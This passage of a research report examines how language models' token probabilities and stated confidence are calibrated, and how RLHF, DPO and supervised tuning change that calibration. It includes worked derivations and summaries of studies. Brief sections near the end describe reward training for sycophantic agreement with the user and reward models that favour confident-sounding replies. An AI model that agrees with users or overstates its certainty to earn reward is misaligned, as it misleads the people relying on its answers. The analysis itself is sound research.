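The measurements of base models so far took confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. People in quiz studies state a figure instead, and a model can do the same by writing "I'm 80% sure". That figure can be wrong even if the model's token probabilities are calibrated, because "80%" is also text that the model has to predict.

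### Predicting the numeral

Suppose writers put "I'm 90% sure" beside their answers to a certain kind of question, and 70% of those answers are right. A base model trained on these texts gives "90%" a probability close to 1 after "I'm". Writers do put "90%" there, so the model is perfectly text-calibrated. But only 70% of the claims marked "90%" are true, so the stated confidence is 20 percentage points too high.

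Log loss would penalise the model for correcting the figure. If the model moved most of its probability to the accurate "70%" and left only 0.1 on "90%", its loss on that token would rise from about 0 to 2.3 nats. The loss also does not depend on what the numerals mean. When the text contains "90%", probability placed on "89%" adds as much to the loss as probability placed on "3%". *ConfTuner* (2025), which proposes a way to train models to state their confidence, notes that the theory of proper scoring rules does not apply directly here because the model outputs a string of tokens, such as "Confidence: 80%", rather than a number.

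If the model also supplies the answer, its stated confidence can be too high or too low. A model that writes "90%" as the writers do but gets 40% of the answers right is overconfident by 50 points. One that knows more than the writers and gets 98% right is underconfident by 8 points. In both cases, as in Gao's argument about borrowed confidence, the stated confidence fits the writers' information rather than the model's.

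In the LessWrong discussion of dynomight's GPT-4 forecasts, Sune distinguished between counting sampled outcomes and reading a probability stated in the text. If a team wins in 70 of 100 sampled continuations of a story, the count gives a probability of 70%, even if a pundit in every story says "90%". Sune thought even the counts would be calibrated only if the prompt was representative and the stories in the training text were not biased towards certain endings.

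Events to which GPT-4 gave a 20% chance happened about 35–40% of the time, and events to which it gave an 80% chance happened about 60–75% of the time. Of the 24 forecasts that dynomight printed as examples, 23 were multiples of 10%, and 11 were 50%. This looks like the rounding that justinpombrio expected a model to copy from people. But GPT-4 was a post-trained model, so the rounding need not have come from pretraining.

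### What people mean by "certain"

People often use expressions of confidence in writing for purposes other than reporting a probability. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, tested how such expressions affect a model's answers, mainly using the base model GPT-3. After each trivia question they added one of 50 phrases, such as "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's", and the model continued from there with its answer.

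Confident phrases made GPT-3's answers less accurate. On TriviaQA, it was right 42% of the time after "I'm certain it's" and 56% of the time after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Across four sets of questions, accuracy averaged 40% after phrases that expressed certainty and 47% after phrases that expressed doubt. Accuracy was particularly low after verbs that presuppose a fact. The model named only 14% of capital cities correctly after "We realize it's", but all of them after many other phrases.

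Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the Pile, a public collection of training text. In its posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. People often wrote "I'm sure" when asking for help, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". A system that predicts text could therefore have learned to associate confident phrases with people who do not know the answer. The counts make this explanation plausible, but Zhou and colleagues did not change the training text to see whether the effect disappeared.

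In the Pile, multiples of 5 and 10 are much more common than other percentages, with large peaks at values such as 50% and 100%. Zhou and colleagues read 100 uses of "100%" in questions and answers, leaving out computer code. Writers negated it in 44 of them, as in "never be 100% accurate", and claimed complete certainty in only three. GPT-3 usually gave the right answer a lower probability after a phrase containing "100%" than after the same phrase with "90%".

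GPT-3 answered 57% of a sample of TriviaQA questions correctly when its answers followed the phrase "I'm 90% sure it's". With no added phrase, it answered 63% of a larger TriviaQA sample correctly, and a more confident phrase cannot supply facts the model has not learned. The 57% figure therefore doesn't measure the accuracy that the model predicts for people who say "90%".

### High, round numbers

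When researchers ask models to state their confidence, the figures are usually high and round. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked five models for an answer and a percentage on eight sets of questions. Most of the percentages were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%. The average ECE was 0.52 for GPT-3, 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for GPT-4. Even GPT-4's percentages were a poor guide to which answers were right. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher percentage than a randomly chosen wrong one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

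Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models may be imitating how people express confidence, citing similar patterns that Zhou and colleagues found in training text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues more firmly that a language model learns how people express confidence and not how often they are right when they do.

The resemblance is weak evidence, because other causes could also produce high, round numbers. When Xiong and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that it was either "a confident GPT" or "a cautious GPT", the distribution of its stated confidence hardly changed. A good imitator of people should have given lower figures when playing a cautious speaker. But GPT-3.5 and most of the other models in the study were post-trained, which could have made their figures higher and less responsive to the prompt.

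A model's stated confidence also depends on how it is asked. In scenarios that called for uncertainty, the model tested in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time in words but 80% of the time on a numerical scale. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, six post-trained models gave the same answers confidence ratings that averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answers were presented as their own than when they were presented as the user's. Who gave an answer doesn't affect whether it is true, so these ratings depended partly on the conversation and were not just estimates of whether the answers were true.

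### Base models that state percentages

Most studies of stated confidence use post-trained models, but *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* also tested the six corresponding base models on MMLU. The experimenters measured confidence in four ways. The first used the probabilities of the answer letters. For the other three, each model judged all four options one at a time, and the experimenters took its confidence from P(True) (the probability of the token "true"), a written percentage, or a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The table gives the base models' calibration errors (ECE).

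| Base model | Answer letters | P(True) | Written percentage | Written phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

Comparing the letters with the written percentages is not quite fair. The letters share a fixed total probability, so a high figure for one option lowers the others, whereas a model can write "80%" beside all four options. P(True) is a better comparison because the model also judges each option separately. It had a lower error than the written percentage in all six models, so separate judgements do not explain all of the difference between the letters and the written percentages.

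The written percentages contained little information about which option was right. Since one option in four is correct, writing "25%" every time would give an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.19. Five of the six base models had worse Brier scores than that. Gemma 3 27B had an ECE of 0.52 and a Brier score of 0.45, close to the 0.52 and 0.46 it would get from writing "77%" beside every option. P(True) also contained little information in some cases. For Gemma 3 4B, it had an ECE of only 0.02, but its Brier score of 0.19 was no better than the score from giving every option 25%.

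The post-trained versions wrote even less accurate percentages, with errors of 0.41–0.71 in their usual chat format. Some of the overconfidence that earlier studies attributed to imitation may therefore come from post-training. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports that, on four sets of questions, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B stated an average confidence of 60–67% and the post-trained version about 88%. Base models write inaccurate percentages, but not always the very high ones typical of chat models.

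### Information that the written number leaves out

A model might write a poorly calibrated percentage because it has no information about its own accuracy, or because it has that information but does not use it when writing the number. Miao and Ungar examined the internals of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to find out which.

The researchers asked the model each question 50 times and recorded how often it was right. They then fitted a linear probe to predict this accuracy from a weighted sum of the model's internal activations as it read a prompt that asked only for an answer. On new questions, the probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy. A second probe, fitted with a prompt that asked only for the model's confidence, explained 85% of the variation in the confidence figures the model wrote. The weights of the two probes were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04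 in every layer (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

Miao and Ungar conclude that the information is present but that the model fails to use it when it states its confidence. They also changed the stated confidence by pushing the model's activations along the second direction, which raised the average on mathematics problems from 66% to 93%. Pushing the opposite way lowered it to 29%.

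The two signals may be less separate than the cosine suggests. Two probes with perpendicular weights can still give correlated predictions if the activations they use vary together. The similarity between the directions also depended on the prompt. With another method of finding them, it reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response. In many studies of stated confidence, the model does both at once, which may make the figures worse.

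*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports a similar separation in post-trained models. It identifies a small group of components that raises stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct, and changing only ten of them greatly improved calibration. The paper leaves a comparison with pretrained versions to future work, so it does not establish whether pretraining creates this group.

### Teaching a base model to state its confidence

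If a base model predicts the number that best fits the preceding text, its stated confidence should be more accurate when an accurate number fits best. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) tested this with the largest base version of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters).

The researchers chose arithmetic because the problems that are hard for GPT-3 differ from those that are hard for people, so it could not get good results by copying human confidence. They first measured how often GPT-3 solved each type of problem. Then they trained it on about 10,000 of its own answers, each labelled with its success rate on that type of problem. One rounding problem, for instance, had the label "19%". The training problems involved mostly addition and subtraction, and the researchers tested the model on other kinds.

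One test consisted of questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". Stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.22 on these, compared with 0.37 for GPT-3's token probabilities (lower is better). The token probabilities were far too low because they were split among many correct primes. If the model gives "37" a probability of 2%, that measures how likely this particular prime is to come next, even though 37 is certainly correct. On multiplication and division, stated confidence did worse than token probabilities, with a score of 0.16 compared with 0.10, and no better than giving the average training accuracy every time.

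Lin and colleagues also gave the untrained model examples in the prompt. Its stated confidence was poorly calibrated at first, improved with 25 examples and was nearly as well calibrated as the trained model's with 50. For this test they averaged the model's five most probable numerals, weighted by probability, so the result describes the model's distribution over numerals better than it describes any single number the model would write.

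Fifty examples cover only a small fraction of the problem types and levels of difficulty, so Lin and colleagues think that GPT-3 already had internal features related to its accuracy, and that the examples showed it which features the numerals should follow. This agrees with what Miao and Ungar found in a newer base model. It also fits the account of a base model as a predictor of text, because the numeral after "I'm" in this prompt depends on how often GPT-3 is right rather than on how people talk, as it would in ordinary documents.

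Examples help less reliably in recent post-trained models. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), three examples slightly improved the stated confidence of three models on arithmetic but slightly worsened it on trivia. Three examples may be too few, since GPT-3 needed at least 25.

### When stated confidence does better

Some studies have found that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in five models trained with RLHF. Token probabilities were unavailable for most of these models, so the researchers asked each question ten times and used the share of the most common answer instead. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.078 for this share and 0.024 for the stated probability. The results for Claude 1 and Llama 2 were more mixed.

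This does not conflict with the results for base models. Tian and colleagues also found that RLHF had generally worsened the calibration of Llama 2's probabilities, so in models like these the written numbers were being compared with less well-calibrated probabilities. In the six base models tested on MMLU, the token probabilities were better calibrated than the written numbers.

Their results do count against the view that stated confidence is only a fixed human habit. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 expressed confidence in phrases such as "almost certain" or "likely", they chose less confident phrases on *TruthfulQA* than on ordinary trivia. People who believe a popular misconception would have no reason to sound less sure of it. But the models were still very overconfident on those questions, and post-training may have taught them to be cautious about well-known myths.

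*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that studies comparing token probabilities with stated confidence have reached different conclusions, and finds that which measure looks better can depend on how researchers compare them, even for the same answers. The effect can be large. In Xiong and colleagues' tests of GPT-3 on arithmetic, the stated confidence had an ECE of 0.77. The probability of the whole response had an ECE of 0.08, but adjusting that probability for the response's length raised the ECE to 0.72.

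### Predicting in probabilities, imitating in statements

A model can imitate the way people state their confidence even if its probabilities are predictions. For example, a model that predicts text perfectly can assign calibrated probabilities to answers and still write "90%" as often as people do.

Comparing the two kinds of confidence can therefore reveal more than either one alone. The comparison becomes more informative if the prompt also contains solved examples with percentages that are all 20 points too high:

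| System | Probabilities of answers | Written percentages | Percentages after inflated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor of text | Calibrated where the text is reliable | Whatever writers would put | Too high |
| Copy of people's confidence | Overconfident | Overconfident | The usual human figures |
| System that reports its own estimate of the truth | Calibrated | Close to its probabilities | Unchanged |

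The results for base models fit the first row best. These models' answer probabilities are fairly well calibrated, but their written percentages are not. Examples with accurate percentages improved the ones GPT-3 wrote. Such examples could also help a system that reports its own estimate, so examples with inflated percentages would be a stronger test.

The comparison alone cannot show that a base model's poor percentages imitate people's well. People's stated confidence is too high, but it usually carries some information about which of their answers are right. The percentages from Gemma 3 27B carried almost no such information, so that model may be predicting human statements of confidence badly. To test this, researchers would have to show people the same questions and proposed answers, record the percentages they write, and measure the model's log loss on those numerals.

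## What happens to calibration when the training objective changes

If log loss makes base models calibrated, further training on a different objective should be able to undo that calibration. Comparing a model before and after such training is the closest thing to a controlled experiment, because both versions share an architecture, a pretraining corpus and most of their knowledge. Most of these comparisons involve RLHF or a related method, which rewards the answers a model writes instead of scoring its probabilities.

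### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known comparison of a base model with its post-trained version is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave both versions of GPT-4 the same subset of MMLU questions and drew reliability diagrams for the probabilities they assigned to the answer letters. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base version and 0.074, about ten times as high, for the post-trained version.

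GPT-4 became less calibrated after post-training, but it did not lose much knowledge. On the multiple-choice questions in the exams OpenAI used, the versions before and after post-training did equally well on average. Post-training therefore seems to have changed GPT-4's confidence in its answers more than its choice of answers.

The company named RLHF as its training method and described some additions to it, such as rewards for refusing harmful requests in the right style, but published no other details of the method. The comparison therefore shows that post-training as a whole harmed calibration, but not which part did.

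### Repairing RLHF models with temperature

A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had found a similar pattern in models that Anthropic trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The models' calibration looked very poor. This did not surprise the researchers, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. But when they raised the temperature to 2.5, calibration became fairly good on three evaluations.

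The same temperature worked for all three. Dividing every output score by one number cannot add information about which answers are right, so the models must have kept most of that information through RLHF. They had mainly come to assign too much probability to the answers they already rated most likely.

Two other results fit this explanation. Kadavath and colleagues note that RLHF models had scored about the same on tests of gender bias as a base model sampled at a lower temperature. In the census test by Cruz and colleagues, the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B ranked people by income equally well, although the base version was underconfident and the post-trained version was overconfident.

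Kadavath and colleagues call this a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot correct. Whether that happens depends on what the training rewards.

### How a reward changes the probabilities

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a reward function scores it, and the training program adjusts the model to earn higher scores. For a question with two options, let *v* be the probability that the model picks its favoured option and *q* the frequency with which that option is right. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the expected reward is

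*qv* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *v*).

If a correct answer is rewarded with 1 and a wrong one with 0, and the more likely of two answers is correct with probability 0.6, a model that picks that answer 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.52, while a model that always picks it gets 0.60. The expected reward on each question is one minus the absolute difference between the probability the model gives an answer and the outcome (1 if that answer is correct, 0 if not). Rewarding correct answers therefore trains the model's probabilities with an improper score, which means that giving the true probabilities doesn't always maximise the reward.

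Developers usually limit how far the model moves from its starting point by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The training program then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(tuned ‖ base),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence here measures how far the tuned model's distribution over answers has moved from the base model's. We can find the best distribution in three steps.

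1. Multiply the base model's probability for each answer *y* by exp(*r*(*y*)/β), where *r*(*y*) is the reward for that answer. Call the sum of the results *Z*, and divide by *Z* to get a new distribution, *t*.
2. Rearranging the definition of *t* gives *r*(*y*) = β ln(*t*(*y*)/base(*y*)) + β ln *Z*. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β ln *Z* − β × KL(tuned ‖ *t*).
3. The first term does not depend on the tuned model. The second is largest when the KL divergence is zero, so the best tuned model is *t* itself.

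The tuned probability of an answer is proportional to its base probability times exp(reward/β). Nakkiran and colleagues use the same operation, called exponential tilting, to describe the adjustments that could lower a model's log loss. If the base model is calibrated, no such adjustment to its confidence can lower its log loss. So if a reward changes the model's confidence in its favoured answers, its log loss on the correct answers must rise.

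#### An illustration with two options

Let the base model be calibrated, and let right answers again earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The tuned model cannot see the answer key for new questions, so assume that it learns only the average reward at each level of the base model's confidence. An answer with base probability *p* then has an expected reward of *p*, and the other option has an expected reward of 1 − *p*. The tuned log-odds are

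ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + (2*p* − 1)/β.

In the table, β is 1/3. The last column shows the effect of a temperature of 2.5, which divides the log-odds by 2.5.

| Base probability | After reward training | After a temperature of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 73% | 60% |
| 80% | 96% | 78% |
| 90% | 99% | 86% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 95% |

The model becomes very overconfident, and answers to which it assigns a probability of 96% are right only 80% of the time. On those questions, its log loss rises from 0.50 to 0.68 nats, while its average reward rises from 0.68 to 0.78. Adjusting a single temperature corrects most of the miscalibration but leaves the model somewhat underconfident about the answers to which it assigns the highest probability.

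Adjusting the temperature works because the term added by reward training is nearly proportional to the original log-odds when *p* is not far from 50%. In that range, the training multiplies the log-odds by about 1 + 1/(2β), which is 2.5 when β is 1/3. I chose this β to match the temperature that worked for Anthropic's models, so the agreement does not confirm the explanation. The calculation does show that an ordinary reward for correct answers is enough to produce this kind of miscalibration.

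A weaker penalty makes the repair harder in practice. If β is 0.1, a base probability of 80% becomes 99.94% and one of 90% becomes 99.996%. The model's exact output scores still distinguish the two, but an experimenter who draws 50 answers to each question will usually get the same answer all 50 times for each. With only those answers and not the scores, the experimenter can't separate the questions by adjusting the temperature.

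Tian and colleagues may have run into this limit, since GPT-4's answer probabilities were less well calibrated than its stated ones even after temperature scaling. However, they estimated the answer probabilities from only ten samples per question, so some of the difference may come from estimation error.

### Christiano's reading of the GPT-4 chart

Paul Christiano argued that the change in GPT-4 is what one should expect from a system that tries to give the best answer. If a model assigns 80% probability to A and 20% to B, he wrote, he would generally want it to answer "A" every time, or better still "probably A", rather than "B" one time in five. For most agents, the probability of saying yes differs from the probability they assign to yes being correct.

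On this reading, a base model's probabilities describe what comes next in a document, and with a suitable prompt, they also indicate how likely an answer is to be true. An RLHF model's probabilities describe what it will say, so the model looks badly calibrated when they are compared with the share of answers that are right, even if it has an accurate estimate of its own uncertainty.

The formula for the tuned model is consistent with this. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the answer with the highest expected reward. If right answers earn the reward, that is the answer most likely to be right, so the tuned model is more accurate than a base model that samples from its full distribution. In the two-option example with a base probability of 80%, sampling gives the right answer 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), while always choosing the more probable option gives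 it 80% of the time.

#### Good calibration at low probabilities

A participant in the same discussion objected that Christiano's account does not explain why the post-trained GPT-4 was much better calibrated between 10% and 40% than between 60% and 90%. If training simply makes a model give its most probable answer, the low probabilities should be miscalibrated too.

The tilting formula offers an explanation when a question has four options. The next table applies it to two invented questions, with a β of 1/3 and an expected reward equal to the base probability.

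| | Base probabilities | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| First question | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 52%, 29%, 14%, 5% |
| Second question | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 93%, 2%, 2%, 2% |

If the base probabilities are accurate, the option that now has 93% is right 70% of the time, a gap of 23 points. The option with 29% is right 30% of the time, so it is almost perfectly calibrated. Rewarding a middling option raises its probability about as much as rewarding the favourite lowers it, while the favourite's excess probability comes from several other options, each of which loses only a little. OpenAI's chart includes all four letters for every question, so it should show large errors mostly at high probabilities. This example assumes only partial sharpening, because a model that had moved all its probability to one option would have no middling probabilities left to plot.

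#### Would better-calibrated probabilities matter?

Others in the discussion were less willing to dismiss the change. They argued that when a model is restricted to "yes" or "no", an ideal reward should depend only on which answer is correct. It would be useful if training also directly rewarded the model for keeping its probabilities accurate. RLHF does not, so anyone who wants to know how uncertain the model is has to find out another way, such as by asking it.

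Asking a model how sure it is works only if the reward also favours accurate statements of confidence. A reward model learns from comparisons between answers, and it would have to penalise "90% sure" by the right amount when "70% sure" was appropriate. Christiano's reading therefore explains the GPT-4 chart well but does not settle whether an RLHF model expresses its uncertainty accurately anywhere else.

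### Supervised and preference tuning compared

GPT-4 changed in several ways at once. Nakkiran and colleagues separated two of the training stages by comparing three models: Mistral-7B, a version of it with additional supervised training, and a version with the same supervised training followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). The last two come from the Zephyr project.

Supervised tuning keeps the pretraining objective, minimising log loss on the assistant's replies in examples of good conversations that developers collect. DPO instead uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, with one marked as better. It raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model.

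The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised versions were better calibrated. This fits the theory Nakkiran and colleagues had proposed.

#### Who wrote the examples

The Zephyr project used conversations generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as its supervised examples, and the model trained on them stayed better calibrated than the DPO version. Good calibration after this stage therefore did not require the new text to be written by humans. It occurred when the model was trained with log loss, as the theory predicts.

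Supervised tuning is also the stage that most plainly teaches imitation, since it is the same procedure as the behaviour cloning that Gao described. If imitation itself destroyed calibration, this stage should have done more harm than DPO, which does not train the model to produce the preferred reply as often as it naturally occurs.

#### What DPO scores

The mathematics of DPO shows why its effect on answer probabilities can be so strong. For a preferred reply A and a rejected reply B, the loss is

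−ln σ(β × change in the log-odds of A over B),

where σ converts log-odds into a probability and the change is measured from the model at the start of DPO. This is a log loss too, but the event it scores is which reply the judge will prefer. Because log loss is proper, the loss is lowest when σ gives the true share of judges who prefer A.

If 80% of judges prefer reply A to reply B and β is 0.1, the best change in the log-odds of A over B is ln(4)/0.1, or about 13.9. This multiplies the odds by 4^10, so two replies that were equally likely before training end up about a million to one apart, even though one judge in five preferred B. Real training stops well before this point, but it moves in this direction. DPO can therefore fit the judges' preferences well and still make the model's probabilities useless as estimates of what is true or of what people write.

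#### A study that found the opposite

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) attributes the damage to a different stage, supervised instruction tuning. It reports that calibration improved with model size and during pretraining, which supports the role of log loss. Instruction tuning then damaged calibration significantly, and poorly distributed synthetic data did more harm. RLHF after instruction tuning made little further difference, even over three passes through the data.

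This result conflicts with the simple rule that log loss preserves calibration and reinforcement learning destroys it. Log loss rewards calibration only on the text it is computed on. The tuned model in this comparison was trained for three passes on Alpaca, a set of instructions with machine-written answers. Repeated passes over a small dataset can cause the same overfitting as in the image classifiers.

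Training on narrow data could also make a model overconfident, even without overfitting. A chat model that writes synthetic answers may answer a question the same way nearly every time, even when it is wrong. A student model trained to predict those answers should become almost certain of them. It would be calibrated in predicting the teacher's text but overconfident that the answers are true.

The small effect of RLHF is easier to explain. With a strong penalty, a reward barely changes the model. If β were 3 in the two-option example, a base probability of 60% would rise only to 62%. The reward might also have favoured style or helpfulness over particular answers to factual questions. The study's results don't directly support either explanation, so the disagreement with Nakkiran and colleagues remains partly unexplained. Together, the two studies suggest that calibration depends on the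 data and the strength of the training as well as the type of loss.

#### Post-trained models in general

In their wider set of tests, Nakkiran and colleagues found many post-trained models miscalibrated on open questions, usually because they were overconfident. When post-trained models reasoned step by step, however, they were underconfident on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2.

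Reasoning makes a model's attempts disagree, which left base models underconfident about their most common answer. Reward training may counteract this by making the model repeat its favoured answers more often, which sharpens its distribution over answers. On easy problems the most common answer is nearly always right, so the model can still be underconfident after this sharpening. On hard problems the same amount of sharpening makes it overconfident. Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident therefore does not by itself show which objective it was trained on.

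### Damage that temperature cannot repair

Adjusting the temperature can correct a model's calibration if the model is overconfident by a similar factor on all its answers, but it can't correct miscalibration caused by rewarding answers for reasons unrelated to their truth.

For example, suppose the reward adds 0.5 for agreeing with an answer the user has suggested, and β is 1/3. The bonus shifts the log-odds by 1.5 towards the suggested answer. If the base model assigns the right answer a probability of 80%, the tuned model assigns it 95% when the user suggests it and 47% when the user suggests the alternative. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive number, which cannot move 47% above 50%, so no temperature can return both figures to 80%. Training for this kind of sycophancy would change which answer the model favours as well as its confidence.

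#### A reward for sounding sure

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a bias of this sort in reward models, which tended to score replies higher when they stated high confidence, regardless of the answer's quality. Reinforcement learning on these scores therefore favors higher stated confidence. If "95% sure" scores 0.5 higher than "70% sure" and β is 1/3, training multiplies the odds of writing the higher figure by about 4.5, whether or not the answer is right.

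The paper compares ordinary PPO, the most common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, with versions that try to remove the bias. One of them, PPO-M, trains the reward model with explicit confidence scores. These results are for one language model answering three sets of questions without reasoning first. AUC measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Share right (PPO) | ECE, PPO | ECE, PPO-M | AUC, PPO | AUC, PPO-M |
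|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 89% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 77% | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

PPO-M improved the ECE on every set, but its confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average stated confidence equals the ECE plus the share of right answers. That is 95–99% for ordinary PPO and 88–90% for PPO-M across the three sets. PPO-M probably said about 90% almost regardless of the question, which would explain both the less informative confidence and the near-perfect ECE of 0.01 on a set where it happened to be right 89% of the time.

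The results were better when the same model reasoned before answering. PPO-M again lowered the ECE on all three sets, and on two of them it raised the AUC, from 0.52 to 0.60 and from 0.58 to 0.66. Correcting a reward model's bias toward high confidence can therefore help, but it is easier to lower a model's average confidence than to make its confidence depend on whether the answer is right.

#### Sensitivity to wording

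Post-training may also make a model's answers depend more on how someone phrases a question. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to the chat version, whose training included RLHF. The comparison used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, which people had typed into a search engine.

They sampled twelve answers to each question, using either one phrasing or several paraphrases. They then measured how well the variation among the answers predicted whether the model was right. They call this calibration, but they measured it with the AUC, which in this report's terms measures refinement.

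| Test and model | One phrasing, 12 answers | Six phrasings, 2 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, base | 87.5% | 88.1% |
| TriviaQA, chat | 79.2% | 83.6% |
| Natural Questions, base | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| Natural Questions, chat | 68.1% | 73.1% |

The base model's uncertainty was more informative than the chat model's, and paraphrasing the question hardly improved it. Paraphrasing improved the chat model's result by 4 to 5 points, which suggests that its answers to a single phrasing did not fully reflect its uncertainty about the question.

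Cox and colleagues also calculated what share of the variation in the answers came from differences between phrasings. With two phrasings and six answers to each, this share would be about 17% if wording made no difference. On Natural Questions it was 26% for the base model and 32% for the chat model. They suggest that post-training may cause a kind of overfitting to particular wordings.

However, sharpening could explain part of both findings. When a model becomes more certain, twelve samples reveal less about its uncertainty. If the favoured answer to a question has a base probability of 80%, all twelve samples give that answer about 7% of the time. After the reward training in the two-option illustration, this happens 61% of the time, and many questions can no longer be distinguished by their samples. Spreading the samples over paraphrases then recovers some of the missing variation.

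The same sharpening magnifies small differences between wordings. If a base model gives an answer 45% of the time under one phrasing and 55% under another, the phrasing accounts for 1% of the variation in whether it gives that answer. After sharpening, the probabilities are 38% and 62%, and the phrasing accounts for 6%. The researchers sampled both the base model and the chat model at a temperature of 0.6. To separate new sensitivity to wording from ordinary sharpening, they would have to sample the chat model at a higher temperature, until its answers varied as much as the base model's, and compare the two again.

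### Rewarding accurate confidence

If the choice of score determines calibration, reinforcement learning should be able to produce it too, given a reward that contains a proper scoring rule. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025) tests this. The model reasons, gives an answer and writes a probability *c* that the answer is right. Its reward is

correct − (*c* − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score.

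If the chance that the answer is right is *p*, the expected Brier score is (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Subtracting this from *p* gives an expected reward of

*p*² − (*c* − *p*)².

The average reward is highest when *c* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The average reward is then *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.49 if the model states 70% and 0.40 if it states 100%. A reward for correctness alone averages 0.70 in both cases, so it gives the model no incentive to state the accurate figure.

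The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier score. With the Brier score alone, a model could earn the maximum by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. The type of proper score matters too. If log loss replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, would have an expected reward of 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, so the model would do better by answering wrongly whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues' guarantee covers bounded proper scores, but the log penalty for a confident error has no upper limit.

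Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and also scored the model's stated probability reportedly improved calibration substantially without reducing accuracy, both on the kinds of questions used in training and on others. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers reportedly made calibration worse. The comparison is informative because the main difference between the two methods is whether the reward scores the stated probability.

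Here the proper score applies to the confidence that the model writes, whereas in pretraining it applies to the probabilities that the model assigns to text. The model still has an incentive to give its best answer every time, so its answer probabilities may become as sharp as those of other reward-trained models while its stated confidence becomes accurate. That confidence is calibrated directly against the answer key rather than through what people write. The objective therefore produces calibrated confidence without training the model to copy human statements of confidence or to predict documents.

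### Does losing calibration make a model more like a person?

In the two-option example, rewarding a model for right answers, taken from an answer key, makes it overconfident even though no person's confidence enters the calculation. This is evidence against the idea that many post-trained models are overconfident because RLHF turns a predictor into an imitator of people, who are usually overconfident too.

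GPT-4's results on TruthfulQA also fit poorly with the idea that post-training turned the model towards imitation. OpenAI reports that the base version was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at avoiding popular misconceptions, and that the RLHF version did much better. For instance, it rejected the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. The same post-training that harmed the model's calibration also made it less likely to repeat common human errors. OpenAI did not check whether the post-training data contained questions from the test, so some of the improvement might come from the model having already seen them.

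Human judgement influences an RLHF model through the ratings. If raters like confident replies, or share a misconception and mark the true answer as wrong, training will reward confidence or penalize the true answer. But a model that learns to please raters need not write as they would. For example, a rater who is quite unsure about medicine may still prefer a doctor who sounds confident.

To test whether post-training mainly sharpens a model or makes it copy people's confidence, we could ask people, the base model and the post-trained model the same questions. If post-training mainly sharpens the model, its log-odds on each question should be close to a fixed multiple of the base model's. If it makes the model copy people's confidence, people's answers should help predict the post-trained model's confidence even after we account for the base model's. We need to compare individual questions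 because overall overconfidence can't distinguish between the two accounts.

### Other explanations of the differences

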